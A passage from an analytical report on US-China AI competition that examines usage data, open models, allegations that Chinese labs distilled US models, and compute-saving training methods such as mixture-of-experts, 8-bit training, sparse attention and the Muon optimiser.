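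### User numbers and open models

China's large population of internet users doesn't give its developers more usage data than their US rivals. Luong (2026) collects web traffic figures for December 2025 in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits that month and DeepSeek had 451 million. Among coding assistants, GitHub Copilot had 304 million visits and Baidu's Comate, the leading Chinese product, had 1.85 million. These figures exclude use through phone apps and code editors, so the real ratios could be quite different. But only a very large error would reverse the comparison for coding, where usage data are most valuable.

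Consumer products could provide more useful data once they start carrying out tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points to a phone from ByteDance and ZTE on which Doubao can operate apps by itself. A record of Doubao booking a ticket would contain the steps and the outcome, which an ordinary chat doesn't. But Brookings notes that such phones have had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat.

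Chinese open models are popular around the world, but their developers see little of how people use them. When another company runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own servers, the prompts and results stay there unless the company shares them. Moonshot saves compute when others serve its model, but it gives up much of the data it would have collected by serving those users itself.

US companies can even gain the user data when they build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, used Kimi to help build its own agent, Composer 2, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Cursor's customers send their work to Cursor, so Cursor, rather than Kimi's developer, can learn from their corrections. Fortune also reports that the US start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

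### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong argues that China could gain a lasting data advantage that US export controls don't address. In what Luong calls the digital loop, Chinese companies release open models, other developers adapt them, and the improvements help the companies build their next models. In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use AI and collect data that improves it. Small, specialised models connect the two loops. A factory can adapt a free model to one job in days, improve it with data from the production line and run it on modest hardware, so restrictions on the most advanced chips do little to slow this process.

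The evidence for the digital loop is good, but it concerns shared models and methods more than usage data. By the end of 2025, developers had published over 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. ByteDance made one of them, a small model for describing videos that became the most downloaded model on the sharing site Hugging Face. This sharing saves Chinese companies a lot of pre-training compute. But US companies can download the same models, and a published adaptation doesn't include its users' records.

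For the physical loop, Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI can be useful in a factory, but not that the factory's data improved a model used anywhere else. Images of one production line would help a model inspect similar products, and perhaps help a robot handle them, but they would do very little for a model that writes software or proves theorems.

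Luong also acknowledges obstacles to sharing the data. China's data security law restricts the exchange of personal data between companies, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Microsoft estimates that AI was less widely used in China than in the US in the second half of 2025, at 16.3% against 28.3%, although its data for China was weaker.

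The argument is more convincing for robots and industrial AI, because China's many factories give developers places to test machines and record what happens. Compute still matters there, since learning from video requires processing a lot of data. The largest training dataset in Luong's comparison of the two countries is for a model of the physical world from the US company Nvidia. It contains 9,000 trillion tokens, mostly from video, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

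## Distillation as a substitute for compute

A developer that lacks chips and paying customers who program can get training data from a competitor's model. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model answers questions or carries out tasks, and the developer trains a "student" model on the results. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Anthropic and the US government object to Chinese developers using US models as teachers in breach of the owners' terms.

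### What a teacher's answers contain

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training minimises

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v, p(v) is the teacher's probability for a token and q(v) is the student's. A customer of a closed model normally gets only its text. In that case p is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for pre-training. People now call both methods distillation, and the dispute over Chinese models is almost entirely about training on text.

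Training on a teacher model's text saves compute because the teacher's developer has already run the failed experiments, prepared the data and done the reinforcement learning behind it. If a student model solves a hard task once in 100 attempts, a developer using reinforcement learning needs 100 attempts on average to get one success, and the score covers only the attempt as a whole. With a teacher that solves the task half the time, the student's developer pays for only two attempts on average, and the teacher's solution shows every step.

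A teacher can also write tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts. Developers can reuse the data it produces. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of compute because they can use the answer to one expensive query many times, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

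Larger projects still need surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over them takes

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train R1, and 1,000 H800s at 25% utilisation could do it in under an hour. But the student must already be a good pre-trained model, and distillation on this scale doesn't replace the compute needed for pre-training.

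### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek's students were mostly Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had pre-trained and released. Epoch AI compares four of them with R1 on AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, and on the MATH and GPQA tests:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
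| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

For the same number of tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters takes about a fifth as much compute to pre-train as one with R1's 37 billion active parameters. The 7-billion-parameter student scored less than 5 points below its teacher on MATH, but 22 points below on GPQA and 24 on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that, for a given score, distillation let the students use several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

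Part of this difference comes from the way scores convert into compute. If a test score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and distillation adds Δ points, the saving is

10^(Δ/s)

If s is the number of points a test score rises with ten times more pre-training compute, a 20-point gain from distillation is equivalent to 100 times more compute when s is 10, but less than 5 times more when s is 30. So distillation appears to replace the most compute on tests that ordinary pre-training improves slowly.

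The benchmarks test different abilities, too. Pre-training probably covers most of the mathematics that MATH requires, so a pre-trained model mainly has to learn to work through problems at length, which it can do from examples. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, and a few billion tokens of worked answers can't cover much of science. The smallest student scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. AIME problems need long chains of correct steps, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps correctly in 82% of attempts, compared with only 36% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

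A developer can make distillation look better than it is by picking examples that match a few tests. Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found two inconclusive cases. Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

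Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If "several" means three to six, the gap would shrink to between 1.7 and 3.3 times. The guess is reasonable, but it covers only the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer still needs chips to serve users and run experiments. It also needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model doesn't learn to handle many kinds of task reliably just by imitating another. US labs can also distil from their own unreleased models, so only part of the saving narrows the gap.

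### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission, according to Lawfare. Google described one case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later accused Alibaba of a campaign larger than any of these.

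In April, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, Axios reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies. The table combines Anthropic's counts from February with the agencies' allegations, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

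| Company | Exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, February) | Allegation by US agencies (September) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Distilled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Distilled 18 US models for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Took reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| Alibaba | No count in February | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
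| StepFun | No count in February | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Zhipu | No count in February | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic says it linked the exchanges to the three companies through technical data about the requests. In Moonshot's case, this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation fairly convincing, but Anthropic published only a summary of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

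Independent evidence of distillation is weaker. Some researchers compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI mentions one such comparison, which could mean that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of synthetic data, but Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give the comparison. The web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a model trained on web data can end up with another model's phrasing even if nobody distilled that model.

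The most heated exchange was about Kimi K3. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Anthropic had actually launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3's release. That is still too short to develop and pre-train a model of K3's size, so Fable can't explain most of K3, but it is long enough to collect a few billion tokens and add them to post-training. Other researchers objected that Kratsios had offered no evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations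 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Chinese officials have both rejected the accusations and defended the method. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called the charges "groundless" and credited China's progress to scientific self-reliance (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). An embassy spokesman called the charges a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told US officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

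Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competing model. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China. The US agencies judged that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but Reuters found none in which it told companies to distil US models.

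### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' advisory describes distillation as "the core" of the six companies' development strategy.

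The published numbers don't support such a strong claim for all six. Epoch AI, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, DeepSeek got 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, Moonshot 34 billion and MiniMax 130 billion. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax's is more than the 100 billion tokens that Lambert thinks could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, so the real totals may be much higher.

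None of these amounts could replace pre-training, for which Chinese developers use 12 to 36 trillion tokens. Pre-training gives a model the broad knowledge and general ability that make it worth training further. Distillation can then account for a large share of what the model gains in post-training, including much of its skill at programming and using tools, which Anthropic says the three companies were seeking.

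The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents confirms that the practice is common, but the papers it describes cover modest projects. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems. Companies are unlikely to publish a paper about distilling a US model for their flagship, so the absence of such papers doesn't show that they haven't done it.

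The agencies also cited distillation to challenge DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million cost of training V3. They said the figure excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek took from US models. If the allegation is true, this is a fair point about the cost of developing such a model from scratch. But it doesn't change how much compute the training run used, because DeepSeek still had to process 14.8 trillion tokens on its own chips. The $5.6 million also excludes DeepSeek's own experiments, and that omission probably matters more.

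Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Chinese developers want credit for their own research. Anthropic supports export controls, and argues that rapid Chinese progress has misled people into thinking the controls don't work. It also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. A shortage of chips does limit how good a student model a developer can pre-train, and how much reinforcement learning it can add afterwards, but it would hardly slow the distillation step. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all 130 billion of MiniMax's estimated tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2.

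### Why ByteDance refuses to distil

The September advisory doesn't name ByteDance. According to two employees who spoke to The Information, founder Zhang Yiming told a meeting of the Seed team in July 2026 that ByteDance would not use distillation as a shortcut, even if this left the company behind its Chinese rivals for now. He said ByteDance should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but didn't explain what those goals were. *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (DoNews, 2026) summarises the employees' account.

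Zhu Wenjia gave fuller reasons in the December speech about Seed's data and chips. Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within a few months. One objection, 智能涌现 reports, is that distillation hides whether pre-training worked. Suppose Seed tries two pre-training datasets, and the models score 40 and 50 on a test. If the team then adds a few trillion tokens of excellent distilled data and both models score 70, it can no longer tell which dataset was better. A developer can avoid some of this problem by testing its models before post-training, as DeepSeek did with V4, but these tests don't fully predict how good the finished model will be.

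Zhu also expects distillation to lose value. Much of what a student model learns comes from the reasoning a teacher model writes out before its answer. Zhu thinks models will do more of this reasoning in their internal activations instead of in words, and that the reasoning they still write out will look increasingly strange. US labs already hide much of their models' reasoning from customers, which also leaves less for student models to learn from.

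The last reason is that copying doesn't teach a developer how to get ahead. The developer receives finished data without learning how the other lab made them, so it gains little experience of its own. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Epoch AI agrees that distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, and that the developer would need new methods of its own to have a chance of overtaking the frontier labs.

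The case for distilling anyway is that a developer has to catch up before it can overtake, a point Epoch AI also makes. If distillation raises a student model's success rate on hard tasks from 1% to 25%, many more of its groups of attempts during reinforcement learning will include a success to learn from. The developer's own reinforcement learning then becomes far more productive, and the student can go on to exceed what it copied. Seed's staff have long argued about whether to distill. According to DoNews, the argument intensifies whenever another Chinese company releases a strong open model, and some employees see the refusal to distill as one reason ByteDance's language models are behind those of other Chinese labs.

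ByteDance can keep to its policy more easily than most because it has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, so it can generate much of the data that a smaller developer would have to take from someone else. Zhu admitted that the policy could still badly hurt the company if its own technology falls behind.

### What restricted releases would do

US labs could make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave distillers with only the weaker models still on general sale. MiniMax's quick switch to a new version of Claude suggests that the newest model is much more useful to a distiller than its predecessor.

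Labs that kept their best models private would lose usage data and the revenue they need to pay for compute. Selling only a smaller version of the private model might not do much to limit distillation. GPT-5-mini is close enough to GPT-5 on everyday questions to be a good teacher model for those questions, though it would be a worse one for obscure facts and difficult work.

Chinese open models weaken the restrictions further. If one company with access to a US model trains on its answers and then releases its own model, every other developer can train on that model's answers without going to the US lab. Some of what the first company's model learned would be lost in this second step. But a restriction has to keep out nearly everyone to work well, and it doesn't affect data developers have already collected.

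The labs can also make their answers less useful to distillers. Anthropic is working on ways to do this without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. The US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Altered answers would hinder distillation least in programming, one of the skills that distillers want most, because a developer can run code and discard it if it fails. They would be more effective in areas such as legal analysis or long reports, where checking an answer takes an expert or another strong model.

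Effective restrictions would do the most harm to the developers with the least compute. These developers would have to replace a few billion tokens of a teacher's finished work with their own attempts, many of which would fail. For the hardest tasks, this would take perhaps 50 times as much compute, if the 1% and 50% success rates from the earlier example are realistic. ByteDance, if it really doesn't distil, would lose nothing and gain on its Chinese rivals.

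## Doing more with less compute, and the compute needed to learn how

A developer can also get more out of the chips it already has. A training method that reaches the same result with half the FLOP helps as much as doubling the compute for that run. Chinese labs have published many such methods, and the most famous example is still DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

Pre-training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run kept 2,048 H800s busy for 54 days, or 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged

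3.3 × 10^24 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. The 35% figure is better for comparing V3 with models trained in 16 bits, because it includes the benefit of 8-bit arithmetic.

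The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the whole run, including the later training stages, at 2.788 million chip-hours and $5.576 million. That excludes salaries and experiments. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at Zhipu or MiniMax, the full compute bill was between $25 million and $45 million. Renting the 2,048 chips for a year at the same $2 per chip-hour would have cost $36 million.

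The run still used little compute for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times as much, and V3 matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek ran. The two models were trained on about the same number of tokens, so nearly all of the difference in FLOP comes from V3 having fewer active parameters.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

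Llama 3.1 uses all its parameters for every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain 257 small networks called experts. One of them processes every token. A router scores the other 256 and picks the best eight for the token at hand. If u is the layer's input, its output is

h = u + E_shared(u) + Σ g_i E_i(u)

where E_i is expert i and g_i is its weight. The weight is zero for the 248 experts that the router did not pick, so the chips can skip them. This is how a model with 671 billion parameters uses only 37 billion of them per token. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, however, the chips holding the others have nothing to do. DeepSeek corrects this by adding a small bias to each expert's score. It lowers the bias after every training step in which the expert was overloaded and raises it after every step in which the expert had too little work.

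A model that used all 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much compute for the same text, but it would also be better, so the real saving is smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that mixture-of-experts models halve the compute needed. The comparison with Llama suggests a larger saving, but it also reflects differences in data and other methods.

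V3's second well-known feature saves memory when the model is in use. To write the next token, a language model compares it with every earlier token, using stored numbers called keys and values. With V3's 128 attention heads, the original method would store 32,768 numbers per layer for each token. V3 compresses them into 576 and reconstructs what it needs. Across 61 layers in 16-bit precision, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 7 GB of chip memory instead of 400 GB. Few developers still used the original method by 2024. Compared with a common alternative that shares keys and values between heads, the saving is about 3.6-fold. The compression does little for pre-training, but it lets one chip serve more users or work on more reinforcement learning attempts at once.

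Training in 8 bits is harder than in 16, because an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. One unusually large number in a block can force the others to round to almost zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor, added up partial results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In its tests, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

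DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slow links. It scheduled the run so that chips exchanged data for one batch while calculating on another, which meant that communication added almost no time to the run.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Chinese developers have since added many more methods. The table lists the main ones and the effects their developers report. It also includes MegaScale, a 2024 training system from ByteDance.

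| Method | Developer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sparse attention | DeepSeek | At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 73% less compute per new token than V3.2 and 90% less attention memory |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot | Up to 75% less attention memory |
| Muon optimiser | Moonshot | Same loss with about 52% of the training FLOP |
| Sparser experts and cheaper attention (Qwen3-Next) | Alibaba | Beats an older 32-billion-parameter model with 9.3% of its training compute |
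| Hyper-connections | DeepSeek | Stronger model; no separate saving published |
| 4-bit weights | DeepSeek, Moonshot | Half the memory of 8-bit weights |
| Overlapped communication | DeepSeek | Inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast |
| MegaScale | ByteDance | 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 chips |

**Sparse attention** matters most for long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares a new token at the end of a million-token text with a million earlier ones. In half of its layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000. A scoring step that takes little compute then selects the 1,024 most relevant entries, and the model runs the full calculation only on those. The other layers merge every 128 tokens and compare the new token with all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Every layer also uses the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually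 matter most.

These savings shrink for short texts, where attention is a small part of the work. DeepSeek began V4's pre-training with sequences of only 4,000 tokens, so sparse attention reduced training compute much less than the table might suggest. It helps most with agents, whose histories grow with every command they run, and with the reinforcement learning used to train them. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for its GLM-5 model. Moonshot and Alibaba instead had most layers keep a running summary of fixed size rather than a list that grows with the text.

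**Muon** changes how training adjusts the parameters. The usual algorithm, Adam, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters as one object. Any such table of proposed changes M can be written as

M = U Σ V^T

where Σ holds the strength of the change in each of several independent directions. Muon sets all these strengths to 1, so a few dominant directions can't drown out the rest. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so DeepSeek repeats a cheap formula ten times. In the last two rounds, it turns each strength s into

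2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A strength of 1 stays at 1, and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996 after one round.

**Hyper-connections** widen the path that carries information from layer to layer. A standard model has one stream, and each layer adds its output to it. DeepSeek-V4 has four streams and learns how to mix them. In earlier versions of the method, repeated mixing could amplify the signal until training became unstable. DeepSeek prevents this by forcing each row and each column of the mixing table to add up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the method adds time equal to 6.7% of a training stage.

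**Four-bit weights** save memory but don't yet speed up DeepSeek's arithmetic. V4 multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit numbers, which runs no faster on current chips than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit weights only in post-training, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3. Smaller weights still help a developer limited to older chips. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 0.8 TB at 4 bits each, so they would fit on one server with eight H200s, with some room left for users' texts.

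MegaScale raises utilisation and leaves the model almost unchanged. ByteDance reported that MegaScale trained a 175-billion-parameter model 1.34 times as efficiently as a standard system. Utilisation was 55.2%, compared with 35% for V3, but high utilisation was easier to reach because the model had no experts to spread across chips.

### Savings in serving users

More efficient inference also frees compute for research. In DeepSeek's DSpark, a small add-on proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, instead of writing them one at a time. This makes generation up to 85% faster, according to *Faster AI, lower costs* (Jiang, 2026).

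Developers can also store the results of processing a text and reuse them. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) reports that the average request to DeepSeek's service on Huawei's Ascend chips contains 98,400 tokens. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of that input earlier in the same task, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request.

### What the savings add up to

A developer can't simply multiply the effects in the table, because many overlap and they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues tested several older improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplied together, the individual gains came to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient.

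Comparing whole models avoids this problem. In its Kimi K3 announcement, Moonshot says that new attention, sparser experts, better data and other changes together gave K3 about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, which was then a year old. With that gain, Moonshot could reach a given level of performance with about 40% of the compute that K2's methods would need. It used this to build a stronger model rather than to cut its bill, since K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.

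*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's latest model, which uses 16 billion parameters to write a token and 8 billion to read one. Before post-training, it roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming. By a rough estimate, training it on 45 trillion tokens with 16 billion active parameters takes 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24. The cost of serving fell even more. In September, DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to the smaller model and charging the smaller model's prices (DeepSeek, 2026).

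These are the developers' own measurements, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. But DeepSeek is unlikely to have replaced its flagship with a clearly worse model. A roughly twofold gain within months is therefore believable, though part of it comes from better data, which takes compute to produce.

### The compute used for experiments

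Developers have to find these methods before they can save any compute, and most ideas fail. Even a single test can use a lot of compute. To check that 8-bit training was safe, DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion parameters twice on 0.9 trillion tokens, once in 8 bits and once in 16. If this model had 21 billion active parameters, like the similar-sized DeepSeek-V2, the two runs took about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of V3's pre-training compute. The test worked, and 8-bit training then saved much more compute than the test used. A developer that runs a dozen tests of this size uses almost as much compute as the final run, whatever the results.

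This is why even small developers spend more on experiments and data than on the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined on research compute outside final runs, and about 8 times as much on final runs. The figures cover different periods and include some spending on generating data, but the US advantage appears to be larger in experiments than in final runs.

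Small experiments can't replace all the large ones. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the loss that recurred even after it went back to an earlier copy of the model. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and found two fixes, but says it doesn't fully understand why they work. One fix has the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20% to training time while active, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a jump.

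OpenAI made a more expensive mistake in 2020, when its researchers published a scaling law that recommended larger models and less data than Hoffmann and colleagues would two years later. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error partly to the small size of the models OpenAI tested. The two recommendations give about equally good results at those sizes and differ only in larger runs, so a developer with little compute could have followed the wrong one without noticing.

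### Savings that grow with scale

Some methods also save more in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues measure this with a function f(C). A new method has a gain of f(C) if it needs only C / f(C) of compute to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is the same at every scale, a method that both sides adopt leaves a tenfold gap at tenfold. If a method is worth a factor of 2 to the smaller developer and 3 to the larger one, the gap in effective compute grows to

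10 × 3 / 2 = 15

The clearest example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers and the move from OpenAI's scaling law to Hoffmann's accounted for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress in algorithms has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller developers.

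This is weaker evidence about the gap between US and Chinese labs than it first appears, because both changes are years old and developers in both countries adopted them long ago. Most of the smaller improvements made to transformers since 2017, and a switch between two optimisers, showed almost the same gain at every size the researchers tried, which would leave the gap unchanged. But their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of V3's active parameters, and they didn't run their own tests of mixture-of-experts models. It is still unknown whether DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods would save more with ten times the compute.

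### How methods spread between labs

Chinese developers' methods usually spread beyond China, and many of them originated elsewhere. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Moonshot showed in 2025 that it worked for large language models, DeepSeek used it with a modified formula in V4, and Moonshot then changed it again for K3. DeepSeek-V4 also uses two techniques that OpenAI described with its open models, one for attention and one for limiting extreme values. The split between reading and writing in V4.1-Flash builds on YOCO, a design Microsoft researchers published in 2024.

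US labs can also copy Chinese labs, and they can see more of their competitors' methods than Chinese labs can. DeepSeek publishes long technical reports, model weights and some of the software that makes its training fast, including a version of its communication software for Nvidia chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about their flagship models. Open publication helps Chinese labs learn from each other, but it also lets US labs use the same methods on more chips.

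A lab with a different model design can read Moonshot's paper and still need months of engineering and its own test runs to use Muon successfully. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation Muon needs, attributes Moonshot's success to several favourable conditions. The training software of the time stored data in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions do not. Moonshot's model also consisted mostly of small tables of parameters, which kept Muon's extra calculation manageable.

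To assess how much imitation helps, Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before the details were public. The team's version scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute. Several developers likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less compute. Knowing that something is possible evidently saves a lot of searching. But Epoch AI notes that a developer still has to run its own training, which might take three months, while the frontier labs keep advancing. It also argues that if imitation were enough, MiniMax and Zhipu wouldn't spend so much on experiments.

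### Whether scarcity makes Chinese teams more efficient

Some analysts think the shortage of compute has made Chinese labs better at saving it. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude because they couldn't just add chips, as US labs initially did. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument, reasoning that a lab short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a failed idea wastes much more compute at a frontier lab because its runs are larger.

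Epoch AI nevertheless expects the labs with more compute to find new methods at least as fast, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google also developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which are among the most important advances.

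The published record supports Burke on attention. DeepSeek has reduced the attention memory needed per token by a factor of 437 since its first model, and its recent reports focus on the resources needed to process long texts. V3 was also more efficient than Llama 3.1, but Meta was not the most efficient US developer, and nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows how much compute their models need for a given level of ability. Google was already offering models that could read a million tokens in early 2024, two years before DeepSeek-V4. It may have found similar savings without publishing them, or had enough chips not to need them.

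Prices are a poor substitute for this missing information. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of US models. But the price of a US model includes whatever margin its developer can charge, and a model that handles only the easier tasks should cost less. Kimi K3 also wasn't cheap, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts its price of $15 per million output tokens with R1's heavy discount.

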